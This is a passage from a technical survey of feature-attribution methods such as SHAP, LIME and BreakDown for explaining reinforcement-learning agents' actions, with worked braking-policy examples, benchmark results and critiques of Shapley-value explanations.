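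A tiny network can reproduce the braking policy. Its inputs, "near" and "fast", are each 1 or 0. The network calculates *h* = near + fast − 1, then outputs *h* if *h* is positive and 0 otherwise. The table compares the explained state, where *h* is 1, with each background state.

| Background state | Change in *h* | Change in output | Credit to "near" | Credit to "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, slow | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
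| Near, slow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Far, fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near, fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The averages equal the exact SHAP values. The original DeepSHAP compared the state with a single average input, which would give the wrong result here. Both features of that input are 0.5, so *h* and the output are 0, each feature gets 0.5, and the contributions add up to 1 instead of 0.75. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, therefore averaged over many separate comparisons, as in the table. They also extended the method to chains of different models, such as a network whose outputs feed a decision tree, a design used in some agents that play from images.

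DeepSHAP is usually only an approximation, even with this correction. Suppose the network instead calculates *h* = 2 × near + fast − 2. Its output is the same as before in all four states, so the exact SHAP values are still 0.375 each. But DeepSHAP now gives 0.417 to "near" and 0.333 to "fast", because the rescale rule shares credit according to the weights inside the network. Two agents that behave identically can therefore get different explanations. DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, designed to bring its results closer to SHAP values. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), this rule treats a unit together with groups of its inputs rather than alone.

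The table below follows Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey. It takes the background data as given and compares each tool with the SHAP values it is meant to estimate.

| Version | Explains | Varies between runs | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any model | Yes | None, or shrinks with more samples |
| LinearSHAP | Linear models | No | No |
| TreeSHAP, background data | Trees | No | No |
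| TreeSHAP, tree's own counts | Trees | No | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | No | Yes |

For a deep agent, the choice is between KernelSHAP, which is slow and noisy, and DeepSHAP, which is fast but can be off by an unknown amount. Running KernelSHAP for longer reduces its noise. More computing time does not fix DeepSHAP's error, but an engineer can estimate that error by running both tools on a few states.

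### LIME fits a simple model around one state

LIME takes a different approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction with a surrogate fitted only in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an agent, the steps are as follows:

1. Describe the state with items a person can understand, each either present (1) or absent (0). For an image, an item might be a patch of similar pixels.
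2. Create many altered versions of the state by switching items off, and run the policy on each one.
3. Weight each altered version by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Select at most K items and fit a linear model to the policy's outputs by weighted least squares.

Limiting the explanation to K items keeps it short. The original version of LIME selects the items with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak slopes to zero, and then refits the linear model with only the selected items.

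To apply this to the braking example, let the items be "near" and "fast", and give the four combinations equal weights. The outputs are 1 for near and fast and 0 for the other three. Among the samples with a near obstacle, the average output is 0.5, and among those without one it is 0, so the slope for "near" is 0.5. The slope for "fast" is also 0.5, and the intercept is −0.25:

fitted output = −0.25 + 0.5 × near + 0.5 × fast

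LIME's linear model predicts 0.75 in the explained state, although the policy's output is 1. For a distant obstacle and a slow car, it predicts −0.25, which is impossible for a probability. Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME does not have to match the policy's output in the explained state, so it spreads the error over all the samples. Giving more weight to samples closer to the explained state reduces the error there. If each changed feature halved a sample's weight, both slopes would rise to 0.67 and the prediction in the explained state would rise to 0.89.

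LIME's 0.5 and SHAP's 0.375 are on different scales and can't be compared directly. LIME's 0.5 is a slope, the change in the fitted output when a distant obstacle becomes a near one. SHAP compares a near obstacle with one whose distance is unknown. The obstacle is near in half of the background states, so the LIME slope corresponds to a contribution of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 relative to the average.

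| Method | Starting value | Near | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakDown, "near" first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| BreakDown, "fast" first | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same type of linear model. The two methods differ in their weights and complexity penalty, which LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb. As a result, LIME can violate local accuracy, as it does here, or consistency.

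One practical advantage of LIME is that it reports how well its linear model fits. The software returns the fitted prediction for the explained state and R², the share of the variation in the policy's outputs that the linear model accounts for. In the braking example these are 0.75 and 0.67, so an engineer who checks them will see that the explanation is incomplete. SHAP's contributions always add up to the right total, which can make its explanation look complete.

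The slopes also depend on how the program creates samples. Staniak and Biecek's live package is a variant of LIME that changes only one feature at a time and gives all samples equal weight, so its samples for the braking example never combine the distant obstacle with the slow car. A linear model can fit the remaining three combinations perfectly, with slopes of 1 and an intercept of −1. These slopes are twice as large as before, although the policy and the state are the same. They correctly show that removing either condition would stop the braking, but the model predicts −1 for the missing combination.

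### LIME's default settings for tables of features

Most agents without camera input receive a list of measurements, which LIME treats as a row in a table. According to its documentation, LIME needs a training set, which for an agent is a collection of recorded states. By default, it divides each continuous feature into quartiles, four ranges that each contain a quarter of the recorded values. It then codes each feature of a sample as 1 if the value falls in the same range as in the explained state, and 0 otherwise. It also defaults to creating 5,000 samples, setting the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and showing up to ten features. It fits the linear model with ridge regression, which shrinks all slopes slightly towards zero compared with an ordinary linear fit.

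Two of these defaults matter most for agents. First, LIME takes the quartile boundaries from the recorded states, regardless of the policy's own thresholds. Suppose the policy brakes for gaps under 20 metres, and one of the ranges runs from 12 to 25 metres. If the gap is 18 metres, LIME gives a single slope to "gap between 12 and 25 metres", a range that includes both states where the policy brakes and states where it does not. The explanation would not reveal the 20-metre threshold and could make the gap look less important than it is. The engineer can turn off the division into ranges or supply different boundaries.

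Second, according to the documentation, the program centres its samples on the average of the training data unless the user sets it to sample around the state being explained. An emergency is far from the average, so relatively few samples will resemble it. The explanation is local only because the program gives distant samples less weight, and the default neighbourhood may be wide enough for routine driving to influence the explanation of an emergency stop.

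### Choosing the output of an agent

All three tools explain a single number, and researchers have chosen different numbers to explain. Beechey and colleagues list six earlier papers that applied the SHAP software to a policy and two that applied it to a state-value function.

When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the number being explained should be the probability of one action rather than the action's numeric label. If a program codes "left" as 0, "do nothing" as 1 and "right" as 2, a policy that goes left in half the background states and right in the other half has an average action of 1, the code for "do nothing". Beechey and colleagues reject this kind of averaging for discrete actions because adding up labels is meaningless.

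Each action then has its own explanation. LIME fits a separate linear model for each action. With SHAP, a feature's contributions to the different actions always add up to zero, because the action probabilities add up to 1 in every state. If "near" contributes +0.375 to braking, it contributes −0.375 to not braking.

A deep Q-network does not output action probabilities, but engineers can explain its estimate of Q(s,a). As with the car at the junctions, a feature can affect the estimate without affecting the choice. Suppose a long distance to the destination lowers the estimates for braking and for keeping speed by 10 points each. SHAP gives the distance −10 in both explanations, although it does not affect the choice between them. Engineers can avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the two Q-values. By additivity, a feature's attribution for that difference is its attribution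 for one Q-value minus its attribution for the other, so the distance gets −10 − (−10) = 0.

For continuous actions, the tools can explain the action itself, and LIME has a regression mode for this. As with the docking ship's five settings, each motor needs its own set of attributions, so one decision by the Ant agent, with 27 features and eight motors, produces 216 numbers. BreakDown's greedy rule may choose a different feature order for each motor, so an engineer who wants to compare motors should fix one order for all of them.

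Engelhardt and colleagues reduce these numbers to one importance score per feature. For each motor, they average the absolute SHAP values over many states and divide by the standard deviation of that motor's settings, so that an action with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate the score. They then average the results over the motors, which hides differences between them. In Swimmer, a simulated robot with three segments and two rotors, the sideways velocity of the front tip had the largest effect on one rotor but very little effect on the other.

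The same researchers plotted SHAP values over time and warn against reading a change of sign as a reversal of the feature's role. The contribution of the tip's velocity to the first rotor changed abruptly from strongly positive to strongly negative, just as the rotor's setting jumped from positive to negative. The velocity was a major contributor to the action before and after the jump, so anyone reading such a plot needs to see the action alongside the attributions.

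## Why additive attributions fail when features interact, and where linear and tree models stand

BreakDown, SHAP and LIME gave different numbers for the braking policy because its two features, "near" and "fast", interact. The interaction accounts for 0.25 of the 0.75 to be explained, and an additive explanation has no separate term for it.

### One number per feature cannot express a joint effect

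The table shows what happens to the 0.25 under each tool.

| Method | Added to "near" | Added to "fast" | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakDown, "near" first | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| BreakDown, "fast" first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

LIME's omission explains why its fitted output for the explained state was 0.75 when the policy's output was 1.

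SHAP's equal split is arguably the fairest, but a reader can't work out the policy's rule from it. If the output is a braking force, with negative values meaning acceleration, a second policy could compute 0.75 × near + 0.75 × fast − 0.5. Both policies output 1 when the obstacle is near and the car is fast, both average 0.25 over the background data, and SHAP gives each feature 0.375 in both. But if the car slows down while the obstacle is still near, the first policy stops braking and the second brakes with a force of 0.25.

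Interactions can also be negative. If a policy brakes when either condition holds, the interaction is −0.25, and SHAP gives each feature 0.125. When both conditions hold, removing one does not stop the braking, whereas under the original rule it does. In both cases the operator sees two equal, positive numbers and cannot tell from them whether the policy needs both conditions or only one.

### A two-year-old on the Titanic

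Gosiewska and Biecek found the same problem in a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) trained to predict whether a Titanic passenger survived. The model predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. Explanations of this one prediction differ even on which features raised his predicted chance.

| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
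|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| BreakDown, class before age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| BreakDown, age before class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |

Both BreakDown explanations use the same model, passenger and data, and both start with the boy's sex. If ticket class comes next, travelling in second class lowers his chances by 7 percentage points, because most second-class passengers were adults. If age comes next, second class raises his chances by 48 points, because the comparison is now with other children, most of whom travelled in third class.

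The disagreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence than the change of sign within BreakDown. All three of LIME's signs are the reverse of SHAP's, as they would be if LIME's numbers referred to the probability of death, although Gosiewska and Biecek present them as effects on survival. The change of sign within BreakDown does not depend on how LIME's numbers are interpreted.

To measure how much an explanation depends on the order of the features, they run BreakDown with many random orders (100 for the Titanic passenger) and report the interquartile range of each feature's contributions. They call this the uncertainty of the explanation, and it applies to SHAP too, since SHAP averages over the orders. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it does not shrink as more orders are sampled. A wide range is a sign of interactions. If no feature's contribution varies, the features act separately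 in this state, but they may still interact in another.

### iBreakDown shows some interactions

iBreakDown, the extension of BreakDown that can check pairs of features, ranks all the separate effects and interactions together by absolute size. It goes down the list, skipping any entry that contains a feature already chosen. It then fixes the chosen features and pairs in that order and reports how much the average output changes at each step.

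For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown shows age and ticket class as a single item worth +53.5 points. All the contributions must add up to about 56 points, which leaves roughly +2 for his sex. His sex contributed −19 in both earlier explanations, so the sign of that contribution also depended on the order.

The single item combines the two separate effects with the interaction, and Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that showing them separately would be better. A more serious limitation is that a pair appears only if its interaction ranks above the separate effects of both its features, which depends on the background data. Suppose obstacles are near in 20% of the background states and, independently, the car is fast in 30%. For the original braking rule, the separate effects are then 0.24 and 0.14 and the interaction is 0.56, so iBreakDown shows one item worth 0.94. If the shares are instead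 80% and 70%, the separate effects are 0.14 and 0.24 and the interaction is only 0.06. iBreakDown then shows "fast" with 0.24 and "near" with 0.20, as if they acted separately, although the policy has not changed.

### How often the benchmark found interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek then ran iBreakDown on 28 public datasets, all with a yes-or-no outcome and fewer than 100 features. For each dataset they trained a random forest and three boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small trees, with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. They explained 50 cases per model, for a total of 5,600 explanations.

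They report that about 71% of these explanations contained interactions, but the rows in their own tables add up to 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
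| All models | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

The paper does not explain the difference. At least one explanation had an interaction in 82 of the 112 dataset-model pairs (73%), which is close to the stated figure but does not match it.

Even the lower figure shows that interactions are common in tree models. It may underestimate how often features interact, because iBreakDown shows a pair only when its interaction outranks both separate effects. But the figure also includes interactions between features that hardly affect the prediction, so it does not measure how often an additive explanation would seriously mislead someone.

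The clearest case is the monks-problems-2 dataset, where models that could represent interactions predicted much better than those that could not. iBreakDown found no interactions in the 50 explanations of the depth-1 model, but at least one in every explanation of the depth-3 model and the random forest.

### Interactions in models that should have none

The 205 explanations in the table's first row are puzzling because a tree of depth 1 tests a single feature, so a sum of such trees is additive and has no interactions to find. Four datasets account for 192 of these explanations.

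Gosiewska and Biecek say that interactions arise from correlations between features in the data. That explanation does not fit the algorithm they describe, which overwrites one feature in every row of the background data and leaves the others unchanged. If the output is g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), overwriting x₁ changes only the average of the first term, so the interaction is exactly zero however strongly the features are correlated.

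A more likely cause is the scale of the output. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs as log-odds, then convert the total to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2. The probability is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Each feature alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.48. The extra 0.28 is an interaction that appears in the probability but not in the log-odds.

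The same can happen with agents, because many policy networks score each action and convert the scores to probabilities in a similar way. An engineer can instead explain the difference between two actions' scores, which avoids interactions that come only from this conversion.

### Exact SHAP values are fast for some models

The claim that SHAP is reliable for linear and tree models can mean either that software can compute the values exactly or that the values describe the model faithfully. The first is largely true.

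*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed that SHAP values can be computed exactly in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to several definitions of a missing feature. The table gives its results for features that may depend on one another. "Fast" means the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

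| Model | Missing features drawn without regard to the known ones | Missing features drawn to fit the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that adds up numbers | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP usually sample missing features independently of the known ones. Exact SHAP values can therefore be computed quickly for a tree ensemble that predicts a thruster's force by summing its trees' outputs, but not, in general, for one that chooses an action by vote.

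One proof that exact SHAP values are hard to compute for some neural networks uses the fact that the values add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Subtracting their sum from the output therefore gives the average. If the network outputs 1 for "brake" and 0 otherwise, an average above zero means that at least one input makes it brake. Marzouk and colleagues prove that determining whether such an input exists is NP-hard for a type of recurrent network, so a fast exact method for SHAP values would also solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

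These results concern exact computation in the worst case. They do not rule out a good approximation for a particular network, or an exact calculation for an agent with only a few features.

Even for trees, the SHAP software may not compute exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, trained decision trees on six datasets with yes-or-no features and compared the software's results with exact Shapley values. The feature rankings matched for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. Small errors are enough to swap features with nearly equal Shapley values, so the low percentage is weak evidence that the errors were large.

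### Exact values for a tree can still mislead

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example of a two-feature tree whose exact SHAP values mislead. The features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the tree outputs 1 without testing x₂. If x₁ is 0, it outputs −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. In the state to explain, both features are 1, and all four combinations are equally common in the background data.

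| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, while fixing it second lowers the average by 0.25. The two effects cancel, so SHAP gives x₁ zero. It gives x₂ 0.25, although the tree never tests x₂ in this state. A reader can see from the tree that x₁ decided the output.

The claim about reliability therefore holds for linear regression but not for trees in general. Linear regression is additive, so it has no interactions. The same is true of a sum of trees that each test only one feature. A tree that tests two different features on the path to a leaf is usually not additive. The Titanic model and most of the benchmark's models were built from such trees.

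For a linear policy such as the MountainCar one, additivity covers each action's score but not the choice between the scores.

If a deep network is distilled into a tree, running TreeSHAP on the tree may give exact values, but they describe the tree rather than the network. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index last of ten features in the decision tree and third in a boosted-tree model. This need not be an error in SHAP, since two models can make similar predictions from different features. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies to the distilled tree too.

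With a small tree, an engineer can read the path that led to an action instead of using attributions, but the path may include tests that did not matter. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that explanations taken directly from decision trees can be arbitrarily redundant. For example, if a tree first tests whether the wipers are on, and both branches brake when the gap is short, the path to braking includes the wiper test even though its result makes no difference.

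### An impossibility theorem

An additive model has no interactions, but an attribution can mislead even when a model has only one feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that each feature in an additive model gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. SHAP and BreakDown have both properties, but LIME is not complete.

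The theorem concerns a user who wants to know what would happen if one feature changed slightly, for example whether an agent would brake harder if the gap grew. The user must choose between two answers using only the attributions. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule for choosing is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a rule correctly identifies one behaviour at least 80% of the time for every model that has it, then for some models with the other behaviour it is correct at most 20% of the time.

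Suppose a policy sets the braking force from the gap alone, the background data contain gaps of 10 and 50 metres in equal numbers, and the gap to explain is 20 metres. Because the gap is the only feature, its SHAP value is the braking force at 20 metres minus the average of the forces at 10 and 50 metres.

| Gap | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 metres | 0.5 | 0.5 |
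| 25 metres | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 metres | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average over background data | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP value at 20 metres | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If the gap grows from 20 to 25 metres, policy A brakes less and policy B brakes more, but their attributions are the same. The average depends on what the policies do at 10 and 50 metres, which doesn't determine how they behave near 20. Neural networks are flexible enough to combine almost any local behaviour with almost any average.

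The theorem does not cover linear models because they do not meet its condition. A user who knows how far a feature is from its average can recover the feature's weight from its attribution, unless the feature is exactly at its average, where the attribution is zero whatever the weight.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks behave better. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used each attribution method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

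A better objection is that SHAP was designed to compare the output with an average, not to predict the effect of a small change. The objection is fair, but people do use SHAP to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

They recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 can move the output by more than 0.01. By their formula, if such a movement is possible, five random changes would detect it with a probability of about 92%. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs. Computing exact SHAP values for ten features with 100 background states takes about 102,000 runs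 and does not show whether the output can move by more than the user's threshold.

### Features that play no part but score highly

Marques-Silva and his collaborators make a different criticism, based on logic. They look for a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set.

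Huang and Marques-Silva give an example that can be adapted into a driving policy. On a wet road, the agent brakes if the gap is short. On a dry road, it brakes if the car is fast. Suppose the road is wet, the gap is long and the car is fast, so the agent does not brake. The wet road and the long gap guarantee this, so the speed is irrelevant. If all combinations are equally common, the exact SHAP values are −0.25 for the wet road, −0.375 for the long gap and +0.125 for the speed.

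If the gap is short instead, the agent brakes, and SHAP gives the wet road a value of zero because a positive and a negative effect cancel, as in the two-feature tree. Yet the wet road is relevant, since it and the short gap together guarantee braking.

To find out how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input, though only about 10% of inputs were affected. In 12% of the functions, a relevant feature scored zero for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

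Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the results for decision trees trained on six datasets are more informative. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, although no relevant feature scored exactly zero.

One defense of Shapley values is that relevance and attribution measure different things. On this view, speed's +0.125 correctly reflects that fast cars brake more often under this policy, even though speed did not matter in this case. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a measure of importance should not give zero to a feature that is crucial to a prediction, or its largest score to one that plays no part in it. It adds that researchers originally justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

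SHAP satisfies its axioms here, because speed changes the average output when the other features are unknown. But an operator who asks why the car did not brake probably wants to know which features determined the decision in this state, and speed's score is a misleading answer to that question.

### Corrected scores and interaction values

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that Shapley values mislead because they count some sets of features that they should ignore. A later paper by the same critics, *The Explanation Game* (2025), attributes the problem entirely to v(S), the average output when only the features in S are known. The proposed fix keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same.

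In the two-feature tree, x₁ alone guarantees the output, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the driving example with the long gap, the wet road and the gap get 0.5 each and the speed gets 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) considers several replacements and notes that one, which averages how often the output stays the same, still has the old problems.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) goes further and discourages using the original scores at all, because it is unclear when they are misleading. This advice seems too strong for additive models, where the effects that cancel in these examples cannot arise.

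The corrected scores are hard to compute for deep networks, because checking whether some features guarantee an action means accounting for every possible value of the others. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for a class of logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are fast to compute. The scores also don't reflect how often situations occur, so a feature that prevents braking in all but one very rare case is treated as guaranteeing nothing.

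They also do not solve the problem of interactions. In the original braking example, neither "near" nor "fast" alone guarantees braking, but together they do, so each gets 0.5. These equal values still do not show whether the policy needs both conditions.

A joint effect needs its own number. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in their work on trees, include one for every pair of features, calculated by averaging the pair's interaction over all feature orders. For the braking policy, the values are 0.25 for "near", 0.25 for "fast" and 0.25 for the pair. From these numbers and the starting average of 0.25, a reader can work out all four averages that SHAP uses, which is not possible from the ordinary SHAP values.

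Gosiewska and Biecek object that averaging over all orders makes it hard to judge how stable the result is. Explanations that include pairs of features can also be too long to be practical for agents. The Ant robot has 27 features and 351 pairs, so explaining one motor's action takes 378 numbers, and explaining one decision by all eight motors takes 3,024. A table of pairs also cannot separately show an interaction among three features, such as in a rule to brake only when the obstacle is near, the car is fast and the road is wet.

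## How the tools fill in missing features, and how much that changes the answer

A neural network needs a number for every input, so BreakDown and SHAP substitute other values for missing features. Several ways of choosing those values are reasonable, and changing the method can move all the credit from one feature to another, even for the same policy and state.

Beechey and colleagues consider two ways to avoid substitution and reject both as general methods. The first is to train a new policy for each set of available features, but a retrained policy solves a different problem, so it may not act as the original agent would with less information. The second is to feed the network a special value that stands for "unknown", but a network trained without this value has not learned to interpret it that way.

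### Marginal and conditional substitution

Let *x* be the state to explain, S the set of known features and R the set of missing ones. X is a state drawn at random from the background data, and *f* is the policy's output. Marginal substitution draws the missing features without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional substitution draws them only from states that match the known features:

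v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The two can differ whenever features depend on one another.

For an agent, Beechey and colleagues write the conditional version as

v(S) = Σ p(s′|x_S) π(a|s′)

where p(s′|x_S) is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s′, given the known features. They prove that this is the best imitation of the policy for anyone who sees only those features, in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error in the action's probability. Earlier studies of agents mostly used marginal substitution, often without discussing it, because Beechey and colleagues found that the SHAP package offered nothing else.

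### States that the agent never meets

Marginal substitution can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a walking robot's knee is fully straight in the state being explained, and the tool replaces its speed with that of a knee in mid-stride from the background data. The network's input now describes a leg that is fully straight but still straightening fast. The network's output for this off-manifold state was never tested during training, but the tool still includes it in its average.

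Suppose the road is wet half the time, a car's wipers are on exactly when it is wet, and the agent slows down on wet roads. One network might do this by reading the road sensor and another by reading the wiper signal. The two networks drive identically because they would differ only on a wet road with the wipers off or a dry road with the wipers on, and neither ever occurs. When the car slows down on a wet road, the network's output is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. With marginal substitution, SHAP assigns all of it to the road sensor for the first network and to the wiper signal for the second.

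That is a useful answer if each network cleanly reads one input. But a real network may do anything in the two combinations that never occur. If its output is *p* for a wet road with the wipers off and *q* for a dry road with the wipers on, marginal SHAP gives

road: 0.25 + (p − q)/4

wipers: 0.25 − (p − q)/4

So the division of credit depends entirely on two states that the car never meets. A dishonest developer could train the network to give convenient outputs in those states, which would change the explanation without changing how the car drives. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, warns that developers can design models to trick explanation tools into giving pleasing explanations.

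The effect also appears in trained models. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) explains why a model rejected a loan application from a 35-year-old. The data included the applicant's age and a "life stage" that depends only on age. KernelSHAP combined age 35 with the life stage "older", which is impossible, and ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a contribution of +0.23. With only valid combinations allowed, life stage got zero and age ranked first. Both sets of values are exact, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

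The model may still use the life-stage column despite its zero. Once age is known, the rule also supplies the life stage, so learning it separately adds nothing. Engineers could write similar rules for a robot, since its joint angles determine where its hand is.

### Credit for features that the policy ignores

Conditional substitution never uses the impossible combinations. In the wiper example, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets 0.25 whichever one the network uses. The wiper signal therefore gets credit even when the network doesn't use it.

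Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this form to argue that conditional substitution is conceptually wrong. They say one should find out what an input does by setting it and leaving the others as they are, as marginal substitution does. They consider Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation better than the conditional average it approximates, and they wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with more accurate conditional averages.

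The argument for conditional substitution is that it measures how much a feature tells us about the output. Someone who sees the wipers moving can predict that the car will slow down, even if the network never reads the wiper signal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether giving credit to such unused features is a merit or a paradox, and finds serious problems with both forms of substitution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between them should depend on the application.

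Marginal substitution seems better for an engineer debugging a network, because it can show whether the network relies on the road or the wipers. The impossible combinations it creates may also be relevant, since a broken wiper sensor would produce one. Conditional substitution suits an observer who wants to know which visible features help predict the agent's actions.

Conditional averages are also harder to estimate. If the features are continuous, there may be no recorded state with exactly the same speed and gap as the one being explained. The tool then needs a model of which values occur together, and Lee and colleagues point out that errors in this model directly affect the attributions.

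In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a second network to predict the agent's action probabilities when randomly chosen features are hidden. Because the training penalises squared error, the best prediction is the average of those probabilities given the visible features. They tested this on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. With eight features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact averages, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. With 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates, but they had no exact values for checking the results. They expect continuous states to be a particular challenge because recorded runs cover them only sparsely.

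### Causal substitution and the robotic lever

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in missing features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that someone sets the known features to their values instead of merely observing them. The missing features then take the values that would result. For example, making the road wet turns the wipers on, but not the other way around.

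Janzing and colleagues also use "do" to justify marginal substitution, but their intervention changes only the number that goes into the network and leaves the other inputs as they were. The causal version changes the feature in the world, so its effects on other features count too. The table shows how each method divides the 0.5 in the wiper example.

| Substitution | Network reads the road | Network reads the wipers |
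|---|---|---|
| Marginal | road 0.5, wipers 0 | road 0, wipers 0.5 |
| Conditional | road 0.25, wipers 0.25 | road 0.25, wipers 0.25 |
| Causal | road 0.5, wipers 0 | road 0.25, wipers 0.25 |

When the network reads the wipers, the causal version still gives the road half the credit, because the wet road turned the wipers on.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two kinds of Shapley value on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy receives eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs a movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. The researchers ran the trained agent for 15 episodes and explained its actions at three moments,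 when it was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The background data came from other episodes.

The causal version required specifying which features affect which. The order was the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of its total for three of the four actions. The causal version gave more credit to the joint angles because the researchers had placed them earlier in the order. Both groups of features describe where the arm is, so the methods were dividing credit for much of the same information.

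When the arm grasped the lever, KernelSHAP gave the most credit to the lever's current angle and the causal version gave it the least. Remman and colleagues found the causal result curious, since controlling the arm requires knowing where the lever is. They still conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. The study did not independently measure what the network relied on, so it shows that the choice of substitution changes how much credit a feature gets, but not which choice was right.

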